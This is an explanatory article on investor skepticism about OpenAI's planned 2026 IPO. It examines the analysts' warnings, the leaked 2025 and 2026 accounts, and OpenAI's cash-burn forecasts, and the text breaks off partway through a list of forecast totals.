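# Investor doubts about OpenAI's IPO in May 2026: cash burn and the record of large listings

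## OpenAI's planned listing and how a US IPO works

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026. In May 2026 news organizations reported that it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. They put its possible value at up to $1 trillion. The same month, financial writers and analysts warned investors against buying. They argued that OpenAI would use up hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, that its growth had disappointed, and that most large IPOs had done worse than the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. OpenAI had not listed by December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a 2026 listing in September (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

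### The company in May 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Unless OpenAI changed this before listing, public shareholders would have no say over who runs the company.

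At the October 2025 reorganization, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion.

Five months later, on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a much higher "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money. Most of the sum was to come from three technology companies. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the $122 billion, was conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

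In May, reporters were still using the October stakes of 27% for Microsoft and 26% for the Foundation. These are only a rough guide to who would own what after a listing, because new shares reduce existing holders' percentages. If OpenAI issued new shares for the full $122 billion round, they would make up about 14% of the company, and a holder with 27% who bought none of them would end up with about 23%. Microsoft's report for the quarter to 31 March still gave approximately 27%, as om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) noted, possibly because the round closed on the last day of that quarter and not all the money was due at once. Nolan (2026), in *The big questions looming over OpenAI’s trillion-dollar IPO*, used the October percentages to estimate that a $1 trillion valuation would make Microsoft's stake worth about $270 billion and the Foundation's about $260 billion,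 before any dilution.

### From draft filing to lock-up

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, usually on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its finances and the terms of the sale.

Since 2017 the SEC has let companies of any size begin the IPO process by submitting a draft, the "confidential S-1", which its staff review before the public sees it. The staff check for missing or unclear disclosure and breaches of accounting rules, then send comments, and the company revises the draft. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* states explicitly that the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. A confidential submission commits the company to very little. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration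 Statements* (2024) explains that a draft needs no signature and is not legally a "filing", although nearly every news report calls it one.

The company must make its S-1 and all earlier drafts public at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings at which the company and its banks pitch the shares to large investors. The published version must include signed audit reports. Most companies of OpenAI's size have to show three years of audited accounts. The SEC accepts two years from "emerging growth companies", but these generally have less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and OpenAI was taking in more than that every month. The roadshow usually comes one to two weeks before the IPO, according to Nolan, so on the tightest schedule the public gets three to four weeks with the accounts before trading starts. For a September listing, OpenAI could have kept its accounts private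 until August or even the first days of September.

During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, collect orders from their clients in an order book, which lists how many shares each client wants and at what price. The banks use it to recommend an offer price, but the company decides. A higher price raises more money for the company, while a lower one makes the shares easier to sell and likely gives the banks' clients a gain on the first day. The SEC calls the offer price a "negotiated estimate" of value and cautions that it may bear little relation to the later trading price.

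Most shares sold at the offer price go to funds, insurers and wealthy clients of the banks. Ordinary investors more often buy after trading begins, when the price may already have moved a long way. Suppose a company sells shares at $50, and they close the first day at $60 and later fall to $54. A pension fund that bought in the offering is up 8%, while someone who bought at the first-day close has lost 10%. Any statistic on IPO performance therefore depends on which starting price it uses.

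Prices in the first weeks can also be misleading. Underwriters may buy shares to keep the price from falling too far below the offer price, and the price may drop when they stop. Supply is also short, because generally only the shares the company has just sold trade on the first day. Founders, staff and early investors usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, typically 180 days. The shortage would have been extreme in OpenAI's case. In October 2025 the company was considering raising $60 billion or more, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), and $60 billion is 6% of a $1 trillion valuation. Such scarcity can push a popular share up steeply at first, and the price can fall when the lock-up ends and many more shares become available at once.

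### The May reports and the June announcement

The $1 trillion figure comes from that same Reuters report and was seven months old by the time of the May warnings. Reuters's sources said the talks were at an early stage and that the numbers and timing could change.

On 20 May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was about to submit its draft, and other news organizations followed within hours. *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (Shetti and Biswas, 2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and aimed to list as early as September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI could submit the draft as soon as Friday, 22 May, though the exact timing was uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported a target valuation of more than $1 trillion,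 according to Capital Brief. All of these reports relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI said only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options". Altman reportedly told staff the same week that filing for an IPO was different from being ready for one.

The reports appeared two days after Elon Musk lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later fell out with. Musk had sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. A win would have put in doubt the corporate structure that OpenAI meant to list, but a jury found that he had sued too late.

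Accounts conflict on when OpenAI submitted the draft. Noqta's *OpenAI Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targets Up to $1 Trillion Valuation* (2026), a news item of 30 May, stated as fact that OpenAI filed on 22 May, and investingLive (2026) gave the same date on 8 June. Semafor dated the filing to Monday, 8 June. OpenAI first commented publicly that day, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of two short paragraphs. The notice gives no filing date, saying only that the company "recently" submitted a confidential S-1, and adds: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

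"Recently" fits 22 May and most days in the two weeks after it. It does not fit 8 June well, so Semafor's date is probably that of the announcement. The 22 May date may be right, but earlier reports had named that day as the soonest possible one, and some outlets may have reported a forecast as an event. OpenAI had certainly submitted the draft by 8 June, and it had not confirmed the submission in May, when the warnings appeared. OpenAI also said in the notice that it had not decided on timing and that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company.

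Two other companies were also preparing very large listings. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had merged with his AI company xAI in February. It was seeking to raise more than $75 billion at a valuation above $2 trillion as soon as June, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the chatbot Claude, disclosed on 1 June that it was moving toward an IPO.

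### Three measures in the argument

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI said in March that it was generating $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. A growing company's annualized revenue is higher than its actual revenue over the past year, and the gap is wider the faster the company grows. For example, if monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, annualized revenue at the end of the year is $24 billion, but the company has taken in only about $18 billion.

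Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. If a company collects $10 billion from customers in a year, pays $12 billion in running costs and buys $3 billion of computer servers, its free cash flow is minus $5 billion, which means it "burned" $5 billion. It has to cover that gap from savings or new funding. Cash burn differs from an accounting loss because accountants spread the cost of the servers over the years they are used, while the cash leaves at once. Paying staff in shares also separates the two, since it adds to the loss but uses no cash.

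The price-to-sales ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly revenue. Investors often use it for companies that have no profits. At a valuation of $852 billion and annualized revenue of $24 billion, OpenAI's ratio was about 36, and at $1 trillion it would have been about 42. Both ratios would be somewhat higher if they used revenue from the previous twelve months, which was below $24 billion because revenue was still growing.

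### No audited accounts

As a private company, OpenAI had no duty to publish audited accounts, and it had published none when the warnings appeared. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue, but outsiders could not check this. On 9 June, the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) still reported that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making or when it planned to turn a profit.

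The public numbers came from elsewhere. OpenAI chose which figures to release, such as the $2 billion a month in revenue, and journalists obtained others from leaks. The technology publication The Information reported revenue of nearly $6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with OpenAI's monthly figure. Microsoft's accounts offered a partial view, since Microsoft has to record the effect of its OpenAI stake on its own results. They showed a net gain of $5.9 billion over nine months, but om.co traced it mainly to the October reorganization and the higher value it put on OpenAI's shares, so the gain does not show how much cash OpenAI was using.

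A public S-1 would have settled much of this. Nolan expected it to show how fast OpenAI was burning cash and how that rate was changing, how revenue was split between subscriptions and business customers, and how much the company spent on computing and on staff. It might also have indicated what OpenAI pays to produce each answer, which matters because an AI company, unlike most software companies, incurs a computing cost every time someone uses its product. Similar disclosures led the office-rental company WeWork to withdraw its IPO once investors learned how unprofitable it was. But Amazon, Uber and Spotify all went public while losing money and stayed unprofitable for years afterwards.

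## What the warnings said and who made them

The writers who warned investors about OpenAI in the spring of 2026 gave three pieces of advice. Jeremy Bowman, a columnist for the Motley Fool, told readers to pass on the shares. Trevor Jennewine, another Motley Fool columnist, told them to wait for a better price. Harrison Rolfes argued in *OpenAI* (2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook, that the company was not ready and would probably list later. A reader could reasonably accept one of these and reject another, because waiting for a better price makes sense only if the shares are worth owning at some price, and listing later helps only if OpenAI's results will improve.

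Several of the warnings came before the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of 20 May on the planned filing. Jennewine wrote about SpaceX and OpenAI on 26 April, and Rolfes published on 28 April. Bowman's column, from about 22 May, and a Reuters analysis of 26 May came after the news. Two more Motley Fool writers, David Jagielski and Chris Neiger, used data from early April in articles that can look like May warnings. Their articles therefore could not take account of the *Journal*'s late-April report that OpenAI had missed revenue and user targets.

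### Bowman's case for passing

Bowman argued that Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI, that OpenAI had missed its targets, that it had about $600 billion of spending ahead, and that its cash flow would stay negative until 2030. Bowman inferred that OpenAI was listing from a position of weakness and concluded that investors should not buy the shares.

The four reasons amount to roughly two serious problems. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, and a competitor was taking some of its customers. The planned spending is a large part of why cash flow would stay negative, so listing both partly counts the same problem twice. Anthropic's growth and the missed targets also overlap, because Rolfes linked the missed revenue targets to business that OpenAI had lost to Anthropic in coding and among large companies.

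None of the four reasons concerns the price of the shares. A company that loses money can still be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough, so Bowman's conclusion follows only if $1 trillion, or whatever price OpenAI chose, was too much for a business in this condition. Anthropic's faster growth is a reason to prefer its shares to OpenAI's at similar prices, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's would beat an index fund.

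The most doubtful claim is that these problems meant OpenAI was "listing from weakness". A company may list because it needs cash or because investors are willing to pay a lot for its shares, and in May 2026 demand for AI companies had pushed the US stock market to record highs. OpenAI also had its March funding round to draw on, although part of that money could depend on a listing. By August its finance chief, Friar, had told staff that it "will be a public company in 2027", and OpenAI could hardly have put the listing off if it had been forced to sell shares in 2026.

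Matt Frankel reported that remark in The Motley Fool's *OpenAI's IPO Won't Likely Happen Until 2027* (2026) and called the company's freedom to choose its timing "a position of strength". Bowman and Frankel wrote for the same publisher three months apart, and their reasoning is compatible, since a company that has to hurry is in a weaker position than one that can wait. The delay counts against Bowman's view that OpenAI had to hurry. It does not show that the business was healthy, because Friar, by Frankel's account, argued for waiting on the grounds that OpenAI was not ready for public scrutiny. Frankel also did not promise that the shares would be worth buying in 2027.

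Bowman conceded that it was too soon to judge OpenAI fully and that its growth could return. These concessions weaken the conclusion quite a lot. If it is too soon to judge, the natural advice is to wait for the accounts before deciding, rather than pass now. Passing is still defensible as a default, since an investor who skips OpenAI can buy an index fund instead and gives up only the chance that OpenAI does better.

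### Waiting for a better price

Jennewine argued that investors should wait for a better price because past large IPOs had disappointed early buyers, and SpaceX and OpenAI would be very large IPOs. He made this argument about both companies in an article of 26 April and about SpaceX alone in an article of 6 May. The argument uses almost no information about OpenAI beyond its size, which is an advantage when the company has published no accounts, but it therefore leaves out anything, good or bad, that sets OpenAI apart.

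Noel Randewich's analysis for Reuters supported this view, finding that an S&P 500 index fund would have been a better purchase than the IPO in about three-quarters of the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the previous five years. The Malaysian newspaper *The Star* also published his article, as *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* (2026). The article is mainly about SpaceX and mentions OpenAI only as a company likely to follow.

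The average company in Randewich's sample had risen 27%, while the index had risen 53% over the same periods. That record favors buying the index fund. Waiting to buy IPO shares makes sense only if they get cheaper, and the record does not show that they did, because a share that rises more slowly than the index still costs more later.

Jennewine's advice depends on large IPOs usually falling below the price that ordinary buyers first have to pay. Randewich offered some evidence that they do, reporting that people who bought during the first day of trading did worse than those who bought at the offer price. For example, Cerebras, a designer of AI chips, listed on 14 May, and within days its shares stood 52% above the offer price but about 27% below their first-day high. Someone who wanted the shares on the first day could have saved money by waiting a week. But waiting is also risky. Astera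 Labs, another chip designer, had risen more than 700% since its IPO in 2024, and a buyer who held out for a much lower price might never have bought it.

Randewich also quoted Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, who said that companies with very high price-to-sales ratios tend to do worst in the long run. Investors pay such prices because the company has a convincing story about its future, and then, in Ritter's words, "stuff could go wrong". This is more useful for judging OpenAI than an argument from size, because it points to something measurable. Randewich put Nvidia's ratio at 24 and SpaceX's at nearly 100. OpenAI's was about 42, so Ritter's warning applies to OpenAI, though less strongly than to SpaceX.

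Dennis Dick, a trader, said that it is hard to make money on such companies without buying before the IPO. OpenAI's history fits that remark. Its valuation rose by nearly half between October 2025 and March 2026, even excluding the new money from the March round, and the general public could not buy shares directly at either date. If early investors have already taken most of the gain, people who wait a few months after the listing to buy will still have missed it. Dick's point therefore supports Bowman's advice more than Jennewine's.

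### PitchBook's argument for a later listing

PitchBook sells data and research on private companies, mostly to professional investors. Rolfes began his April note by pointing out that OpenAI had committed to spending more than $1 trillion on computing, and that this commitment would not shrink if its revenue fell. The company had then missed several monthly revenue targets. Rolfes reasoned that stock market investors would want several more good quarters before they believed that so much spending could lead to positive cash flow. He therefore considered a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 unrealistic and one in mid- to late 2027 more likely.

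Rolfes forecast a delay but did not present it as good for OpenAI. The note's subtitle is "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait". Rolfes expected Anthropic or the data company Databricks to list first, after which investors would judge OpenAI against a competitor with healthier finances. By June, when a listing in late 2026 again looked possible, Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, called the case for listing before Anthropic "compelling". Together, the two notes suggest that OpenAI had no good date to list, because it may well have been unready and also had reason to hurry.

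Friar argued most plainly for a later listing. According to The Motley Fool, Altman reportedly wanted to go public in 2026 at a $1 trillion valuation, while Friar was in no hurry and said she was not worried about beating Anthropic to the market. Altman later agreed with her, at least in public. According to the headline of *IPO Delayed* (Duprey, 2026), he called a 2026 listing "ill-advised". XTB's *OpenAI IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on 19 November. In April, Rolfes had correctly predicted that OpenAI would not list in 2026 and that a competitor might list first.

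His reasoning was weaker on another point. In late April, Altman and Friar had jointly called reports of friction between them over computing costs "ridiculous". Rolfes treated the denial as evidence that the reports were true, arguing that healthy companies do not need to deny such things. He offered no figures on how often denied reports turn out to be accurate. By his reasoning, almost any response would count against the company, since confirming the reports would have been worse and silence would hardly have reassured anyone. Later accounts of a dispute over the IPO date make some disagreement plausible, but they concern a different question.

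### PitchBook's "underweight" rating

The June note also rated OpenAI "underweight", which for a fund manager normally means holding less of something than its share of the market would suggest. The rating rests largely on PitchBook's own scoring system, in which it grades AI companies out of 10 on capital efficiency, quality of revenue, independence in computing, governance and the strength of their defenses against competitors. OpenAI scored 4.8. Rolfes divided its $852 billion valuation by that score to get $177.5 billion per point, nearly 12 times the figure for Databricks, and concluded that OpenAI's price had "fully decoupled" from its quality.

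Most of that gap comes from size. Investors valued OpenAI at more than six times as much as Databricks, and it had roughly five to six times the annualized revenue, by PitchBook's estimates. Two companies with identical scores would show a sixfold gap if one was valued at six times as much as the other. The difference in quality scores, 4.8 against 8.9, accounts for a factor of less than two. The same note includes a fairer comparison, valuation divided by annualized revenue, which was 26 to 34 for OpenAI, about 25 for Databricks and about 21 for Anthropic. OpenAI still looks expensive next to Anthropic, which is growing faster, but by much less than a factor of 12.

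Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, republished the research for ordinary investors and stated its claim more bluntly. A headline shown with Morningstar's *Anthropic’s leaked financials reflect fast growth, but not a $2 trillion valuation* calls OpenAI "the worst value among its peers". That is true in dollars per point, but SpaceX's xAI was far more expensive relative to revenue, at 78 times.

In April the score was 4.2, and Rolfes thought it might fall below 4, with governance suffering most from the reported quarrel between Altman and Friar. Instead, by June it had risen to 4.8, and governance had gone from 3 to 4. A score that rises within weeks of a forecast that it might fall is a shaky basis for a figure as precise as $177.5 billion per point.

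PitchBook did do something useful that few warnings of this kind do, which was to state what would change its mind. Rolfes said he would move to "neutral" if OpenAI's public S-1 showed any two of the following:

- a gross margin above 40% in the second or third quarter of 2026, up from 33% (gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, here mainly computing)
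- existing business customers spending at least 30% more than a year earlier
- more than half of revenue coming from businesses and developers
- total computing commitments below $400 billion, with ways out of the contracts

These are specific enough to check. But according to the note, the S-1 would probably leave out most of the information needed, including revenue by segment and a reconciled total of commitments, though it would partly address most of the important gaps. OpenAI had not published its S-1 by December, so investors could not yet apply the test as Rolfes had set it.

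### The prediction of an "ugly" disclosure

In early May, a writer who signs as Ed argued in a newsletter from Prof G Media, the company of the business professor Scott Galloway, that outsiders did not know OpenAI's costs, margins or losses with any precision. Investors, he wrote, had so far priced the company on "podcast appearances and press releases". He gave no advice to buy or sell, but argued that the adjustment would be "ugly" once OpenAI listed and had to publish the real numbers.

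The first half of this is sound, but the second half does not follow, because numbers nobody knows might turn out better than expected as well as worse. The author's main evidence was the market's reaction to the *Journal*'s late-April report, when Nvidia, Broadcom and other companies that depend on AI spending lost about $350 billion of value in a day. By the newsletter's own account, the report gave neither OpenAI's revenue target nor the size of the shortfall. The drop suggests that investors were nervous and that many other shares depended on OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of what the accounts would contain.

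Friar's reluctance to list is somewhat better evidence, because she had seen the accounts. The newsletter describes her as a former Goldman Sachs employee who knew how Wall Street would react. But a finance chief can want more time for routine reasons, such as building the reporting systems a public company needs.

The newsletter cites an estimate that OpenAI would need more than $500 billion of yearly revenue by 2029 just to cover its computing costs. That figure is hard to believe, because the newsletter also puts OpenAI's planned spending at $600 billion over five years, an average of $120 billion a year. The two numbers are inconsistent even if much of that spending comes in the later years. The claim that OpenAI would soon run out of private money also looks too strong. The author doubted how many private rounds of $40 billion OpenAI could raise, but the company had announced one three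 times that size in March.

### Interests and evidence

The Motley Fool publishes free columns and sells subscriptions to its stock recommendations. Frankel's August article includes an advertisement for a "Total Conviction" signal about a company a hundredth the size of Nvidia. Steering readers away from a famous IPO suits that business because it leaves them looking for something else to buy. This does not make Frankel's reasoning wrong. According to the article, neither he nor the Motley Fool held any of the stocks it mentioned, and a columnist could not have bet against OpenAI's shares because they were not on the market. The more likely bias is toward a clear verdict on a company that many people want to read about.

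Nasdaq.com republishes Motley Fool columns with a disclaimer that the views are the author's, so the appearance of Bowman's column there did not mean that the exchange shared his doubts. Nasdaq competes for large listings and would have earned fees from OpenAI's.

PitchBook's income depends more on professional clients, who have reason to leave if its research is poor. Its notes are also much more detailed, but they end with a statement that nothing in them is a recommendation to buy or sell any security, which is hard to reconcile with an "underweight" rating. The banks working on the IPO and OpenAI's existing shareholders had much larger interests in the opposite direction.

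None of these writers had OpenAI's accounts. They lacked the figures on cash and costs, as well as other details that Nolan hoped to find in a public S-1: how much stock OpenAI was giving its staff, what Altman owned and earned, and which risks the company itself considered serious. Rolfes used much the same public material as the columnists. His June note cites the technology news site The Decoder for OpenAI's margins and cash burn, and a page of statistics in SQ Magazine for its share of the business market.

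The agreement among the warnings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rolfes, the Prof G newsletter and probably Bowman took their claims about missed targets from the same late-April reporting. Their accounts also differ, as Prof G Media says OpenAI missed its revenue target for 2025, while Rolfes says it missed monthly targets in early 2026.

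## How much cash OpenAI burns

Bowman's most serious criticism of OpenAI was that its cash flow would stay negative until 2030. It is hard to tell from news reports how much cash the company is losing. For 2025 alone, they put its spending at $34 billion, its operating loss at $21 billion, its net loss at $38.5 billion, and its cash burn at only about $8 billion. All four figures are probably right, but only the cash burn bears directly on how much new money OpenAI needs.

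### The leaked accounts for 2025

The best evidence on 2025 is a set of audited accounts that leaked on 15 June 2026, a few weeks after the warnings. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main figures. It appeared in a newsletter that is usually very critical of AI companies, but the *Financial Times* verified the figures. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the direct cost of serving customers, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. Its operating loss was therefore $20.9 billion, up from $8.8 billion in 2024.

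Most headlines used the net loss of $38.5 billion, nearly eight times the 2024 figure. It far exceeds the operating loss because it includes a non-cash charge of $41.55 billion. Until the reorganization of October 2025, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into shares, not ordinary shares. US accounting rules treat such rights as a debt that grows as the company's valuation rises. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the *Financial Times*'s reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who put this effect at about $30 billion. OpenAI's reported loss therefore grew largely because investors valued the company more highly.

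The operating loss and the charge total $62.5 billion, which interest and other items reduced to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then subtracted another $21.8 billion to reach $38.5 billion. This last step looks like ordinary accounting, in which a parent company assigns a subsidiary's outside owners their share of its losses. The $38.5 billion is therefore the parent's share of a paper loss of about $60 billion. Zitron describes the subtraction as removing costs, and found the same step in the 2024 accounts unclear.

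The *Financial Times*'s sources also excluded share-based pay, credits for Microsoft computing and other non-cash items, which left a loss of about $8 billion. The Decoder reports that internal documents obtained by The Information gave the same figure for cash burn in 2025. So about $13 billion of the operating loss used no cash that year. Neither report breaks down the $13 billion, but both named items were large. heise online's *OpenAI Before the IPO* puts share-based pay at an average of about $1.5 million per employee. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, half of OpenAI's total costs, so covering even part of that with credits would have saved a lot of cash.

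Leaving out share-based pay makes sense for estimating how long OpenAI's cash will last, but less sense for deciding whether to buy the shares, because new shares issued to staff dilute other shareholders.

Confusing net loss with cash burn can make it look as if OpenAI had lost control of its costs. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion that year against $13 billion in sales, for a "net loss" of $9 billion. OpenAI's accounts showed the same revenue but a net loss more than four times as large. However, OpenAI was also forecasting a cash burn of $9 billion at the time, so the figure in Fortune's article probably measured cash burn. OpenAI ended up burning slightly less cash than it had forecast.

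### The first quarter of 2026

On 16 June, The Information published OpenAI's first-quarter figures from documents the company had shared with its shareholders. According to the report, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the quarter and had revenue of $5.7 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, 2026). *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) adds an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a net loss of more than $21.3 billion.

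| Measure, in billions of dollars | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Total costs | 34.0 | 15.0 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| Net loss | 38.5 (parent's share) | 21.3 |
| Cash burn | about 8 | 3.7 |

About $12.4 billion of the quarter's net loss was another non-cash charge from revaluing investors' rights. The *Financial Times*'s sources had expected the charges from the reorganization not to recur, so they were either too optimistic or thinking of only some of those charges.

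Share-based pay, at slightly more than $2.3 billion, explains part of the gap between the $9.3 billion operating loss and the $3.7 billion burn. Without it, the loss was just under $7 billion, which companies call an adjusted operating loss. The adjusted operating margin was about minus 122%, meaning that OpenAI lost about $1.22 on this measure for every dollar of revenue.

That is still about $3.3 billion more than the cash it burned. The reports do not itemize the difference, but the timing of payments probably accounts for much of it. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron. Computer rental counts toward the loss when OpenAI uses the computers but toward burn only when it pays, so burn is lower than the loss when unpaid bills grow. Customers who pay for a year in advance also lower burn relative to the loss, because the cash arrives at once while the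 revenue is counted month by month. Microsoft credits may have covered some costs too, as they did in 2025. Interest also reduced burn slightly. The quarter's net loss was about $0.4 billion smaller than the operating loss and the revaluation combined, which suggests that OpenAI earned roughly that much on its savings.

OpenAI still has to pay its outstanding bills, so the $3.7 billion it burned in the first quarter probably understates how fast it was using cash. At that rate it would burn about $15 billion in the year, but its own forecast was $25 billion. To reach that forecast, it would have to burn an average of about $7 billion in each remaining quarter, nearly twice as much as in the first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* cites The Information's caution that burn could swing from quarter to quarter.

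Losses did grow after that. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, so the full operating loss was about $13.5 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) understates the third-quarter loss by calling the $10.9 billion an operating loss without noting that it is adjusted.

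These losses give only a rough idea of cash burn. Adjusted losses for the first nine months of 2026 total about $28 billion. If burn had stayed at 53% of the adjusted loss, as in the first quarter, OpenAI would have used about $15 billion of cash by the end of September. If payments had caught up with costs, the figure could be nearer $28 billion, which would exceed the forecast for the whole year.

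### Why OpenAI buys so little equipment

OpenAI's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, was only $46 million in the first quarter of 2026, less than that of the business software company Salesforce. Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that this spending was low because OpenAI rents its computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and joint ventures such as Stargate, which buy the chips and build the data centers. Capital spending made up only about 1% of the quarter's cash burn, and the rest went to daily operations.

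Renting computers delays the cash burn but can increase the total. Suppose a set of servers costs $4 billion and lasts four years. A company that buys them spends the full $4 billion in the first year. If it rents them for $1.2 billion a year, it burns $2.8 billion less in the first year but pays $4.8 billion over four years, because the rent also covers the owner's borrowing costs and profit. OpenAI therefore burns less cash now than it would if it owned its computers, but more of the cost falls in later years.

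The same arrangement explains why OpenAI reported no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March. A promise to buy computing in 2029 does not normally appear as a debt in 2026, because the supplier has not yet provided anything. OpenAI has made roughly $665 billion of such promises. 龙 reports that OpenAI disclosed the total to its shareholders, so Dina's description of the promises as hiding off the books is a little unfair. Still, anyone who looked only at the balance sheet would badly underestimate what the company has to pay.

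### The forecasts

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have become public mainly through leaks, and they have changed a great deal. One early set of internal documents forecast a $14 billion loss in 2026 and a profit in 2029, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. OpenAI passed that loss within the first half of 2026. In early 2025, it expected to burn $46 billion over four years and to generate cash from 2029 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029*, 2025). By September 2025, the burn forecast had risen by about $80 billion, to $115 billion through 2029 (Reuters, *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports*, 2025).

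Early in 2026 OpenAI raised its cash burn forecast again. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* lists an expected burn of $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027, $85 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029, then positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the projection in May was about $305 billion.

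In January, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) cited a separate estimate by the investment bank HSBC, which projected a funding shortfall of $207 billion by 2030.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Period | Measure | Amount | Public by May 2026? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | 2025–2028 | Cash burn | $46 billion | Yes | PYMNTS |
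| September 2025 | OpenAI | 2025–2029 | Cash burn | $115 billion | Yes | Reuters |
| By January 2026 | HSBC | To 2030 | Funding shortfall | $207 billion | Yes | Nolan |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | 2026 only | Cash burn | $25 billion | Yes | The Decoder |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | 2026–2029 | Cash burn (sum of four years) | $218 billion | Yes | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | 2026–2030 | Negative free cash flow | about $305 billion | Probably not | Stan |
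| July 2026 | OpenAI | 2026–2030 | Negative free cash flow | $278 billion | No | Stan |

The claim that OpenAI would burn "hundreds of billions" before 2030 was therefore barely defensible in May, and only on the early-2026 forecast. The outdated $115 billion forecast does not support it. heise online was still using that figure at the start of 2026 and described it as the burn over the next three years, although it covered five. In May, the Indian magazine Outlook Business reported the newer figures of $25 billion for 2026 and $85 billion for 2028, but also said that cash flow would turn positive in 2029. The forecast that includes the $85 billion figure has OpenAI burning another $51 billion in 2029, so the magazine had probably mixed an old forecast with a new one.

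HSBC's $207 billion is not interchangeable with the $218 billion figure, so their closeness is not enough to support the same claim. Nolan describes the shortfall as the gap between what OpenAI generates and what it needs to spend, which sounds like burn. But a bank's estimate of a funding shortfall usually also allows for cash the company already has or can expect to raise, so the burn behind it may be larger. HSBC was also less hopeful about sales than OpenAI, forecasting revenue of at most $213 billion in 2030, and it made its estimate before the $122 billion funding round in March.

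Stan points out that the $278 billion was an improvement of $27 billion on the May projection and finds it odd that people reported it as alarming. That is true as far as it goes, but a longer comparison looks much worse. Adding up the forecasts in The Decoder's table for the same five years, 2026 to 2030, gives these totals:

- early 2025: $14 billion of cash generated
- September 2025: $69 billion burned
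- early 2026: $179 billion burned

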